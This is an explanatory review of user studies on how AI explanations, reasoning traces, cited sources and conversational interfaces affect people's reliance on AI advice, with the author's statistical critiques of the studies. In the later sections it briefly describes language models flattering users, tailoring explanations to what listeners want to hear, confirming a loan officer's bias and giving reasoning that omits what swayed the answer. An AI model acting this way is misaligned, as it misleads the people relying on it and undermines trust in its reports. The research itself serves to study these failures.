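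Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law school admission test. After screening, about 100 people remained in each condition. Some saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation was usually highlighted phrases chosen by LIME. No automatic method could explain the logic questions well enough, so one researcher wrote arguments of up to two sentences, drawing on a test-preparation book for the right answers and inventing a supporting argument for each wrong one.

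People did better with the AI's help. On beer reviews, they were right 82 per cent of the time alone and 89 per cent of the time when shown the AI's recommendation and confidence, while the AI alone was right 84 per cent of the time. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews, accuracy was 88 per cent with highlights for the predicted class. These overall results combine two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to raise accuracy when the recommendation was right, but for beer reviews and logic questions it lowered accuracy when the recommendation was wrong.

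Book reviews were an exception, as explanations improved accuracy by about 5 per cent when the AI's recommendation was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right. Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious mistakes taught people to rely on the AI less. The logic questions deserve more attention than they usually get in this context, because their explanations were short written arguments like those language models now produce on request, and the arguments for wrong answers misled people.

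### Text against saliency maps

The most direct comparison of text explanations and saliency maps comes from medicine. For *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each looked at 80 X-rays, with one AI suggestion per image, such as "pneumonia", and decided whether the condition was definitely present, maybe present or not present. Twenty of the suggestions came with no explanation, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with text and 20 with both. The researchers told participants that they were using four different AI systems, but the same image classifier made every suggestion. They selected the images so that the classifier was right 70 per cent of the time.

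The model is old by current standards. It joined an image classifier to a small text generator, following a design the group had published in 2022, and was trained to imitate sentences from radiologists' reports. It couldn't answer follow-up questions. A current language model would write more fluently and might diagnose more accurately, so the effects may differ in size.

Across all suggestions, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. When the suggestion was wrong, however, participants who saw text were 6.2 points less accurate than those who saw saliency maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than those who saw both (*p* < 0.05 for each). Participants agreed with the AI 67.3 per cent of the time when shown text, compared with an average of 63.8 per cent in the other conditions. By the formula above, a loss of 6.2 points on the 30 per cent of images with wrong suggestions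 lowers overall accuracy by 1.9 points, which a gain of 2.7 points on the other 70 per cent would cancel. With a less reliable classifier, the same behaviour would have lowered overall accuracy.

Kayser and colleagues also examined whether the content of an explanation mattered. Three radiologists rated each explanation's factual correctness from 1 to 7. An explanation of a wrong diagnosis could still score well, because the radiologists rated how correctly it pointed out signs relevant to that diagnosis. For example, it might accurately describe a shadow on the lung that has some other cause. Splitting the explanations at the median rating gave four combinations of right or wrong diagnosis and higher- or lower-rated explanation.

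| | Suggestion is wrong | Suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Less correct explanation** | *Revealing*: its faults help expose the mistake | *Confusing*: its faults cast doubt on good advice |
| **More correct explanation** | *Misleading*: it makes a mistake look sound | *Convincing*: it supports good advice |

Revealing and convincing explanations are useful because their quality matches that of the advice. In one revealing case, the AI wrongly suggested that part of a lung had collapsed, and poor explanations helped participants notice the error. In a misleading case, it wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and highly rated explanations led participants to agree.

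For these useful explanations, accuracy with text and map together was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation, 4.5 points higher than with maps alone and 7.1 points higher than with text alone. With saliency maps, accuracy fell by 4.9 points when the explanation was misleading or confusing. Text did not show the same pattern, and people tended to go along with it whether or not its content was sound. This helped them in the confusing cases, where accuracy was 6.6 points higher with text than with maps, because participants accepted good advice despite a poor argument for it. In the misleading cases, text made them 10.1 per cent more likely to agree with the AI than no explanation did.

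That last figure matters because the 6.2 and 7.3 point differences across all wrong suggestions come from comparisons with other explanations. The clearest evidence that text was worse than no explanation concerns only the more correct half of the texts. Some effects were no longer significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the many comparisons they ran, although the advantage of the combination for useful explanations remained. The radiologists who supplied the right answers agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.45 to 0.50), even after the researchers excluded the most ambiguous images.

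Participants' preferences were clearer than their performance. They ranked text highest of the four systems, with an average rank of 1.85, followed by the combination (2.05), no explanation (2.98) and saliency maps (3.11). Slightly more people ranked the combination first than text (40.0 per cent against 38.9), but more ranked text second. They also thought the system with maps was 17 per cent less accurate than the one with text, although both systems' suggestions came from the same classifier. A hospital that chose between text and maps by asking its doctors would have picked text, which left them more exposed to the AI's mistakes.

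### Explanations, sources and contradictions

Most people now encounter written explanations when a chatbot answers a factual question. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied this setting with 308 participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight two-option questions with help from a supposed AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, half included an explanation, and half included three links to sources, so each of the eight combinations appeared once.

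ChatGPT had written the explanations in advance, in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked it why the right answer was right and, in a separate prompt, why the wrong answer was right, so both kinds were equally polished. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the internet. Kim and colleagues measured reliance as agreement between the participant's final answer and Theta's. The last column below is the average accuracy over right and wrong answers.

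| Shown with Theta's answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The first row looks odd because people accepted more wrong answers than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer, so the wrong answer often seemed natural. Some participants who agreed with Theta would have given the same answer without it. Agreement is therefore only a rough measure of reliance, and comparing the rows is more informative than looking at any single figure.

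Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11.0 points and of wrong ones by 4.6. Average accuracy rose slightly because the first increase was larger, but Kim and colleagues don't report a significant difference between the two. When Theta explained its answer, participants rated how well it had justified that answer almost the same whether it was right (5.52 out of 7) or wrong (5.51). Explanations also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65 per cent with neither explanation nor sources to 28 per cent with an explanation.

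Sources, by contrast, raised acceptance of right answers by 6.2 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10.0, a significant difference between the two effects (*p* = 0.002). Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent, undoing most of that reduction.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When sources accompanied a wrong answer, participants who opened at least one reached the right answer 37 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may account for some of this gap. The links led to real pages with mostly accurate information, but several participants said that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible. That habit would be dangerous with a system that cites poor sources.

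People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent (*p* = 0.002). For example, Theta's answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. The researchers hadn't planted the contradictions, which occurred in the explanations for three of the 12 questions, so something else about those questions could have made people more doubtful. None of the explanations for right answers contradicted itself, so the study can't show whether contradictions would also lead people to reject right answers.

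### Arguments for and against

If a one-sided explanation pushes people to accept an answer, the explanation could also include the case against it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared this format with the explanations that users of language models usually see. The problems were in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and came from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an explanation but would mostly struggle to solve the problem themselves.

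The answers came from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Each participant judged whether eight answers were correct, four of which were wrong, and earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgement. There were five conditions with 25 people in each:

- the answer alone
- the answer with R1's full reasoning trace
- the answer with a summary of the trace by another model
- the answer with an argument that it was correct
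- the answer with arguments that it was correct and that it was incorrect

A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the arguments in the last two conditions, so they were not self-explanations.

Palod and colleagues use "false trust" for the share of accepted answers that were wrong. In the notation above, this is

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{(1-c)\,w}{c\,r + (1-c)\,w}$$

which simplifies to *w* / (*r* + *w*) when half of the answers are wrong. It is easily confused with *w* itself, the share of wrong answers that people accepted. Both have the same number on top, but false trust divides it by everything people accepted, while *w* divides it by all the wrong answers they saw.

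Without an explanation, for example, participants accepted 58 of 96 right answers and 52 of 96 wrong ones. False trust was 52 out of 110, or 47.3 per cent, and *w* was 52 out of 96, or 54.2 per cent. (The counts in this condition and the for-and-against condition fit 24 people rather than 25.)

| Explanation | Right answers accepted (*r*) | Wrong answers accepted (*w*) | Accepted answers that were wrong | Correct judgements |
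|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 53.1% |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 58.0% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 57.5% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 60.5% |
| For and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 60.4% |

The conditions rank differently on the two measures. Showing no explanation produced the highest false trust rate. But people accepted the largest share of the wrong answers they saw when given the one-sided argument, and on this measure the trace was no better than showing no explanation. The one-sided argument had a lower false trust rate than no explanation because it also persuaded people to accept many more right answers, so wrong answers made up a smaller share of the answers they accepted.

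False trust is the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, so it matters to someone who has just accepted one. *w* is the relevant measure for deciding whether an explanation will protect users from a model's errors. Arguments for and against an answer did best on both measures, but they led people to accept fewer right answers than traces or one-sided arguments did.

That drawback would matter more if the model were right more often. Suppose it was right 90 per cent of the time instead of half, and people still accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. They would then judge 70.8 per cent of answers correctly with one-sided arguments and 66.2 per cent with arguments for and against, which reverses the order in the table. People would probably accept more answers if they noticed that the model was so reliable, so this isn't a forecast. But it shows that the best explanation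 in a test where half of the answers are wrong may not be the best one in use.

### Checking the claims against the numbers

Palod and colleagues make stronger claims than their results support. They write that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but by their own definition of false trust, both reduced it. They also describe arguments for and against as the only format that helped people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. But the gap between *r* and *w*, which measures this ability when half of the answers are wrong, was 21.0 points with traces and 20.8 with arguments for and against. Summaries of the trace, like arguments for and against, also improved both acceptance rates compared with no explanation.

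The paper's claim about people who couldn't solve the problem also needs correcting. Arguments for and against did best among people who thought they might solve it given more time, with 64.0 per cent correct judgements compared with 61.7 per cent for traces. Among those who said they could not solve it, traces did better, with 58.9 per cent correct compared with 56.7 per cent, and had slightly lower false trust.

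The significance tests compare arguments for and against with each of the other conditions on accuracy, acceptance of right answers and acceptance of wrong answers. Two of these 12 comparisons were significant at the 0.05 level. Arguments for and against led to more correct judgements than no explanation (*p* = 0.032) and to fewer accepted wrong answers than one-sided arguments (*p* = 0.017). Neither result would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 12 tests, which requires a *p* value below about 0.004. The evidence also depends on the method of analysis. In a simpler calculation, the gain in correct judgements over no explanation is 7.3 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval (−2.6 to 17.0) that includes zero.

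The paper's main warning rests on comparing the usual kinds of explanation with no explanation, but no statistical test covers that comparison. Acceptance of wrong answers was 3.8 points higher with one-sided arguments than with no explanation. If each judgement were independent, the 95 per cent interval for that difference would run from about −10 to +18 points, so such arguments could have done harm, had no effect or helped. The 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments is more promising. A new study would need about 310 judgements of wrong answers per condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of that size. With four wrong answers per person, that means about 78 people in each condition, three times as many as in this study, and somewhat more if some people are more trusting than others.

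The ratings of helpfulness are less ambiguous. After each answer, participants said whether the AI's reasoning had helped them understand how the model reached it. They said yes for 83.0 per cent of the one-sided arguments, 72.4 per cent of the arguments for and against, 64.0 per cent of the summaries and 56.5 per cent of the traces. Yet another model had written the one-sided arguments without seeing R1's trace, so they could describe a way to reach the answer but not how R1 had reached it.

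Participants accepted 86.7 per cent of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6 per cent when they didn't. But they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful, 55.8 per cent compared with 66.7 per cent. With arguments for and against, participants judged more answers correctly when they found the text helpful, 64.0 per cent compared with 50.9 per cent.

### What the case against can offer

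The content of the opposing argument probably matters as much as its presence. One problem in the study was to find

$$\int_{-\pi/2}^{\pi/2} \frac{x^2\cos x}{1+e^x}\,dx$$

R1 correctly answered π²/4 − 2. The argument for this answer worked through the solution. The answer contained no real mistake, so the argument against it listed mistakes that somebody *might* make, such as a wrong sign or a forgotten factor of one half. A list like this could accompany almost any calculation. It may make readers more cautious, but they have to check the steps to learn whether the caution is justified. Palta and colleagues' experiment shows the risk, since seeing arguments on both sides made right answers seem less likely.

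A larger, earlier test gives little reason to expect a big improvement. Bansal and colleagues tested explaining the AI's two most likely answers instead of only the first, which for the logic questions meant showing two competing written arguments. In a pilot study with beer reviews, the second explanation seemed to reduce overreliance. In the main study, with about 100 people per condition, overall accuracy did not differ significantly between one explanation and two on any task.

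Bansal and colleagues also tried giving the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low. This was sensible because in each set of 50 reviews, the AI was wrong on seven of the 25 with lower confidence and on only one of the other 25. People agreed less often with the uncertain recommendations, but their overall accuracy was not significantly better than with the confidence score alone. The researchers suggest this may be because an argument that makes people suspicious of a recommendation doesn't necessarily help them find the right answer. On a logic question with four options, for example, someone who rejects a wrong recommendation still has to choose among the other three.

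## Checking and questioning an explanation

A reader who doubts a model's answer needs a way to check it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only if it helps the person verify the answer. This claim covers people who use an AI's advice to decide individual cases. Fok and Weld accept that explanations that don't help with verification may still help someone debug or audit a model.

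### What makes an answer checkable

In Fok and Weld's main example, an AI answers that a maze has a path from its entrance to its exit. Without an explanation, people can only trust the answer or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws the path, they can check whether it crosses a wall. They can then accept the good answers quickly and save their effort for the rest.

This can produce *complementary performance*, in which the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*, the person working alone is right with probability *h*, and the explanation always shows whether the AI is right. If the person solves the problem whenever the AI is wrong, then

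$$\text{joint accuracy} = a + (1-a)\,h$$

If people can check an AI's answers perfectly, an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time raises the accuracy of someone who scores 80 per cent alone to 82 per cent, and of someone who scores 50 per cent to 55 per cent. So even a poor AI helps a little if people can check its answers, but perfect checking doesn't make up for a lack of skill.

The same kind of explanation can let a reader check the answer in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia is enough to check where Einstein was born. But when the task is to decide whether a film review is positive, highlighted praise for the special effects doesn't let the reader check the answer, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

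A failed check may also leave the question open. If a proposed path out of a maze crosses a wall, that path is wrong, but the maze may still have another way out. Some answers can't be checked in advance. A loan officer can verify that repayments would take half of an applicant's income, but not that the applicant will default. For this reason, Fok and Weld object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the advice turned out to be correct. If two people submit identical applications and only one later defaults, following the same advice counts as appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other. They would ask instead whether the person relied on the judgement, their own or the model's, that was more likely to be right given what was known at the time.

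Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier experiments as evidence. They judge that the explanations allowed verification in five tasks, all of which showed complementary performance. Among the other 24, only three showed it, and they might have done so without the explanations. Four of the five successes used written rationales, but so did three of the other tasks, so writing the explanation in sentences was not enough. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves when the results were already known.

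They also argue that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. If someone solves a puzzle by intuition and writes a proof afterwards, the proof misdescribes how they found the solution, but anyone can check it. The argument holds if the question is whether the answer is correct. Verifiability doesn't help a regulator who wants to know whether a lender's model used postcodes, because checking the applicant's debt doesn't show whether it did.

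### When people bother to check

People don't always check what they could. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice between costs and benefits rather than a fixed weakness of human thinking. In simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

$$q \times b > k$$

where *q* is the chance that checking will correct an error, *b* is the value of a right answer and *k* is the effort of checking. If an AI is wrong a fifth of the time and checking always corrects the error, checking is worth 10 cents when a right answer earns 50 cents, but only a fifth of a cent when it earns one cent.

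Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in five experiments with 731 people. A simulated AI suggested which of four exits led out of a maze, and its accuracy was usually about 80 per cent. In small and medium mazes, highlighting the AI's path did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong exit. In the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, highlighting reduced this overreliance. Raising the bonus for each correct maze from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance.

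Another experiment compared a highlighted path through a maze with the same path in words ("left, left, up, right"). People who read the words accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the highlight, and about as many as people with no explanation. Few studies compare text and highlighting with identical information. But a maze is a spatial problem, and readers had to translate each word back into a move. An argument about a legal rule would be easier to write down than to highlight.

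In a small exploratory test, the part of the path beyond an illegal wall crossing turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit.

Whenever the AI was wrong in the maze task, its path went through a wall, so a careful reader could always catch the error. Most written explanations lack such a clear sign of error, and a false rationale from a language model may have none. This could explain why Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024), in *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, found the opposite pattern with feature-based explanations, which reduced overreliance on easy decisions but not on hard ones. Unlike seeing a path cross a wall, judging whether a feature should count for or against an answer takes knowledge of the subject, which people are more likely to have when the decision is easy.

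### Highlights, sentences and long traces

In the loan example, a highlight on the debt takes a second to read, but the only claim the loan officer could check is that this figure mattered to the model. The sentence "The repayments would take up more than half of the applicant's income" takes a little longer, because the officer has to find two figures, divide one by the other and decide whether half is too much. That is still quick, and it could expose a false statement.

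A long reasoning trace contains many such claims. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, split 13 traces into 2,030 sentences and classed 1,171 of them as checkable, an average of 90 per trace. Checking 90 sentences at 20 seconds each would take half an hour. The reader would also have to work out which claims the answer depends on, because models abandon some lines of thought and correct others. A reader has to check every step that matters before accepting a proof, although one error is enough to reject it.

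An explanation is easiest to check when it includes every step the answer needs and little else. A shorter version isn't always easier to check, because it may leave out the faulty step, and Park and colleagues found that people often overlook missing steps.

### Finding planted errors in six formats

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how the layout of a reasoning trace affects people's ability to check it. Fifty people, recruited through university classes, read GPT-5's solutions to arithmetic, factual or logic problems in six formats. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 had solved correctly in every format, then added a single error to some of the traces, such as a wrong calculation or a false premise.

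Each participant worked on three problems. The first tested whether they understood the structure of the reasoning, the second whether they could find errors, and the third how much they trusted it. At the end, they chose the format that had helped them most, except for five who saw no difference.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Picked the faulty step | False alarms on sound traces | Would rely on it (1 to 5) |
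|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 3 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 | 3.32 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 11 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 | 4.04 |
| Several attempts and a majority vote | 0 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 | 3.37 |
| A plan, then its execution | 13 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 | 3.88 |
| A series of smaller questions | 11 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 | 3.52 |
| A general template, then its application | 7 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 | 3.54 |

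Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats with a plan or smaller questions but check plain reasoning better. The evidence is strongest for the comparison between plain reasoning and plans. In every format, participants reported a problem in at least 92 per cent of the traces with a planted error, so the formats differed mainly in whether people could locate the error. The third column leaves out participants who didn't name a step. When they are included, people located the error in 21 of 24 plain traces and 12 of 24 traces with a plan. By Fisher's exact test, chance would produce a gap at least that large about once in a hundred times.

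The case against smaller questions is weaker. Participants most often chose this format as the one that made errors easiest to locate, and they located most of the errors. Lim and colleagues stress its high rate of false alarms, but the difference is only five false alarms against two for plain reasoning. Only the smaller-question and template formats had planted errors in factual problems, so the mix of problems also differed. The plan beat plain reasoning in overall preference by just two votes.

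On the questions about structure, between 45 and 64 per cent of responses named a step where the reasoning changed approach, with the template format highest. But that format produced the least agreement about which step mattered most (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.11, compared with 0.37 for several attempts). These questions had no answer key, so agreement shows only that a format led people to the same step.

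Lim and colleagues also warn that people trust the preferred formats without wanting to verify them, but their ratings give this little support. People trusted plain reasoning most, and in every format the average response leaned towards verifying before a real decision. The trust ratings also came from traces without planted errors, so they can't show whether people would withhold trust from faulty reasoning.

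### Making traces readable

Developers train models to produce reasoning traces because the traces improve answers, but a trace that improves answers may be hard to read. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, trained four small models to answer questions about which events overlapped in time. They used DeepSeek-R1's traces, summaries of those traces, explanations based on them, or short traces that a program had generated and that were correct by construction. Three of the four models were most accurate when trained on R1's traces.

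They then showed each kind of trace to 25 people. On a five-point scale, participants rated R1's traces 3.46 for whether they could follow each step, compared with 4.84 for the program's traces. Participants also found R1's traces much more mentally demanding (4.65 against 2.31). One set of questions was labelled "faithfulness" but covered whether the reasoning had gaps and agreed with the given facts. Readers can judge that, but they can't judge whether a trace reports what determined the answer.

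Software can organise a trace without shortening it. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to divide R1's traces into four phases: defining the problem, a first solution, rechecking and the final answer. Readers saw the phases as blocks or on a timeline and could click through to the original text. One participant compared the raw text to "a book without chapters".

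Eighteen people tried both displays and the raw text. Their summaries of the model's strategy had a median score of 1.5 out of 2 with either display and 1.0 with raw text. The block display significantly reduced their workload. They also estimated the share of the trace spent on rechecking far more accurately with the displays, but the displays showed that figure directly.

The clearer layouts did not make participants better at judging the answers. Seventeen of the 18 judged the answer correctly with raw text, 17 with blocks and 16 with the timeline, and the time they took did not differ significantly. The problems were too easy to reveal an improvement. One was to find the total number of hair clips Natalia sold if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. The study shows that a clearer layout can help people understand a trace, but not that it helps them catch a mistake.

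*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of that. Among 125 participants, error detection was 73.5 per cent with an ordinary trace, 80.6 per cent with an interactive version, and 85.6 per cent when the interface presented the reasoning as a graph. People also responded faster with the graph, taking 57.9 seconds compared with 64.7. Static headings and plans may therefore help people check reasoning less than an interface that lets them work through it.

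Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models about how they look for errors. Some started by asking whether the plan was reasonable, some went straight to key assumptions or results, and one started by looking for repetition as a sign that the model was having trouble. Self-corrections and sudden jumps made it hard to connect conclusions with their premises. To check a claim, users searched the web or compared it with what they already knew.

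Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, a tool that flags suspicious steps and shows which later steps depend on them. In one trace, a model gave a baseball statistic with the words "but I'm not sure", then treated it as established a few steps later. A reader who started near the end would have missed the doubt, but a participant found it by tracing the tool's links back from the later steps.

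The tool caught 80 per cent of the errors that human annotators had marked, but only about 31 per cent of the steps it flagged were wrong. Readers therefore have fewer steps to check, but most of the warnings are false. In interviews, 16 people rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. These ratings were opinions, and the study had no comparison group working without the tool.

### Asking a follow-up question

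A conversational system can respond when a refused applicant asks "Why wasn't I approved?", which a static saliency map can't do. This fits Miller's description of explanation as a social exchange. The value of the reply depends on how the system produces it.

*TalkToModel* (2022) introduced a system for conversations about any classifier that works on tables of data. A user can ask about a group of patients, then ask what would happen if the men in that group had higher glucose. The system uses the earlier turns to work out which men the user means.

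A system like this can get its answer from the classifier. Suppose the lender's model approves loans at a score of 0.50 or above and gives an applicant with a debt of £12,000 a score of 0.45. To answer "Why wasn't I approved?", a program can reduce the debt in steps and rerun the model each time. If the score is 0.48 at £10,000 and 0.51 at £8,000, the reply can be "With a debt of £8,000 and everything else unchanged, the model would have approved you." The program could also run an attribution method and report that the debt lowered the score more than any other feature did.

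A language model that made the decision itself can write the same sentence about £8,000 without running anything. The model may have some knowledge of its own behaviour, so the figure might be right, but it is a prediction rather than a test result. Asking "Are you sure?" only produces more text. The applicant can't tell the two kinds of reply apart by their wording, so an interface should show whether a calculation lies behind the answer and what the program changed. Even when the program runs the model, it may misunderstand the question, or a language model may misreport the result, as happened with the SHAP scores in Feustel and colleagues' study.

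Better access to a model doesn't guarantee better decisions either. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a conversational interface with a dashboard of explanations. The conversation improved people's understanding of the AI system and increased their trust in it. But people relied too much on the AI with both interfaces, and more so when language model agents powered the conversation. The researchers suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand a system more fully than they do. A conversation could easily strengthen that illusion, because each fluent reply answers the question just asked, and people may stop before asking the one that would have exposed an error.

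Conklin and North (2026), in *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, propose a workspace where users could do more than ask questions. They could mark an assumption in a trace as wrong and have the model continue from the corrected version, with the original kept for comparison. Conklin and North point out that deleting a sentence on the screen doesn't change the model's computation, and that the same assumption may survive in a later summary. They plan to compare the workspace with ordinary chat but have no results yet. They also cite a study in which highlighting parts of a trace helped people recognise right answers but also made wrong ones more persuasive.

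### Fitting the text to the reader

A language model can explain the same decision differently to a developer, a loan officer and an applicant. Qiu, Rudzicz and Zhu (2024), in *Scenarios and Approaches for Situated Natural Language Explanations*, tried to measure how well models do this. They chose 100 claims, wrote three explanations of each, one per audience, and compared the models' explanations with their own.

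Their matching score measures whether a model's explanation for one audience is closer to the human explanation for that audience than to the other two. If *e* is the model's text, *h*₁ the human text for the intended audience, *h*₂ and *h*₃ the other two, and sim their similarity in meaning, then

$$\text{matching} = -\ln\frac{\exp(\text{sim}(h_1,e))}{\sum_{c=1}^{3}\exp(\text{sim}(h_c,e))}$$

Lower scores are better, and a text equally similar to all three would score ln 3, or about 1.10. Naming the audience in the prompt gave an average of 1.046, and naming the audience and its interests gave 1.021. The improvement is small, partly because the formula compresses differences and because explanations of the same claim resemble one another.

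GPT-4 scored worse than the older GPT-3.5, which Qiu and colleagues attribute to GPT-4's long, detailed lists. Both models are now dated, but the problem with the measure remains. A detailed answer might suit some readers better than the short human text, and the study included no readers to test this.

The dataset also shows how fitting an explanation to its audience can turn into telling people what they want to hear. To support the claim that educational technology can be meaningful, students are told that learning will be enjoyable, teachers that they will have less routine work, and parents that they will get help with their children's studies. None of the three explanations includes a reason to doubt the claim.

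Explanations of a model's decision can similarly drift towards what the listener already believes. Suppose a loan officer thinks freelancers are unreliable and asks whether that is why the model rejected a freelancer's application. A system that tries to satisfy the officer may say yes, even though the reason was the applicant's debt. Fok and Weld note that explanations that match people's intuitions can feed confirmation bias, that people often explain away those that don't, and that interactive explanations can reinforce existing biases. There is little direct evidence that explanations drift over a conversation, but Turpin and colleagues' tests of reasoning traces give reason to expect it. In those tests, a user's stated opinion could sway a model's answer without being mentioned in its reasoning.

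Designers can reduce the risk by settling an explanation's content before its wording. The system first tests which features changed the decision, and the language model then explains those results in terms the reader knows. An applicant may need to know the debt in pounds, while a developer may need to know its effect on the score, but neither explanation should list freelance work as a cause if changing it left the decision the same. A researcher could test for drift by having the system explain the same decision to two loan officers with opposite opinions of freelancers, then comparing the causes given to each.

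## What a human-centred framework has to measure

An explanation can pass one test and fail another. For example, an explanation that misreports a model's reasons may still help a doctor check a diagnosis, while a faithful one doesn't help an applicant who can't understand it. A framework for judging written explanations therefore has to specify which qualities matter for each purpose and how to measure them.

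### What existing proposals cover

Liao and Vaughan (2023), in *AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs*, start from the reader's goal. They argue that a good explanation must, at a minimum, be relatively faithful to how the model works, understandable to the reader and useful for that goal. Someone debugging a model may need a more faithful explanation than someone using a chatbot for a low-stakes task.

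Liao and Vaughan's own earlier studies show why usefulness needs a separate test. In one, showing people the inner workings of a simple linear model made them worse at catching its mistakes, apparently because there was too much to take in. In another, users of code-generation tools mainly wanted to know how to write better prompts, so even a perfectly faithful account of why the tool wrote one line of code wouldn't have helped them much. But Liao and Vaughan give neither a threshold for faithfulness nor a procedure that a lender, for example, could use to set one.

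*Beware the Rationalization Trap!* (Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2022) requires an explanation to represent the model accurately, leave nothing out, and take account of the reader's *mental model*, meaning their existing picture of how language works. An accurate explanation succeeds if it matches that picture or the reader is willing to revise it. A reader who won't revise it may explain the mismatch away and end up with a false account of the model. A reader who accepts an inaccurate explanation also ends up with a false account, while one who doubts it isn't directly harmed but learns nothing. The same text can therefore succeed with one reader and fail with another. Sevastjanova and El-Assady suggest asking readers questions along the way to find out what they have understood.

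Completeness is the weakest of the three conditions. Sevastjanova and El-Assady concede that it may be impossible, and Miller found that people rarely expect a full list of causes. A more workable rule would be to include everything that would change what the reader does next. Sevastjanova and El-Assady also consider only whether the reader understands, not whether someone who understands a refusal can do anything about it.

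Herrera (2025), in *Making Sense of the Unsensible*, lists four dimensions: faithfulness, truthfulness, plausibility and contrastivity (whether the explanation shows why the model gave one output rather than another). Herrera adds a fifth, comprehensibility, when discussing measurement. Truthfulness means agreement with the input and with outside facts. It is a valuable addition because it separates claims such as "your repayments would take half your income" from claims about the model.

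Herrera's loan example shows that an explanation can do well on some of these dimensions and badly on others. The SHAP values are −0.35 for the applicant's credit score, −0.25 for income, −0.15 for debt and +0.10 for length of employment. The system's reply gives the credit score and income as reasons against approval and length of employment as a reason for it, but omits the debt, which had a larger effect than employment. When the applicant asks about a higher income, the system answers that about $43,000 would probably lead to approval. SHAP values can't provide that figure, and the example doesn't mention rerunning the model with the higher income, so the answer may be wrong even though it is clear and contrastive.

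Herrera recommends assessing faithfulness partly by checking whether similar inputs get similar explanations. Large unexplained differences suggest a problem, but consistency is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that told every refused applicant "Your debt is too high" would be perfectly consistent, whatever had caused each refusal. None of the five dimensions directly measures what people do after reading the explanation.

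### Acting on an explanation

Herrewijnen and colleagues want to fill this gap with *actionability*, the ability of an explanation to help people make informed decisions and take effective action. They argue that self-explanations are highly plausible, partly because models tend to agree with their users and because training rewards answers that sound coherent and helpful. But the faithfulness of these explanations is questionable, and existing tests can't establish it either way. Even a faithful explanation can be too technical for its readers or irrelevant to their task, so researchers should also test what people can do with it. Herrewijnen and colleagues present actionability as a complement to faithfulness, because an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon".

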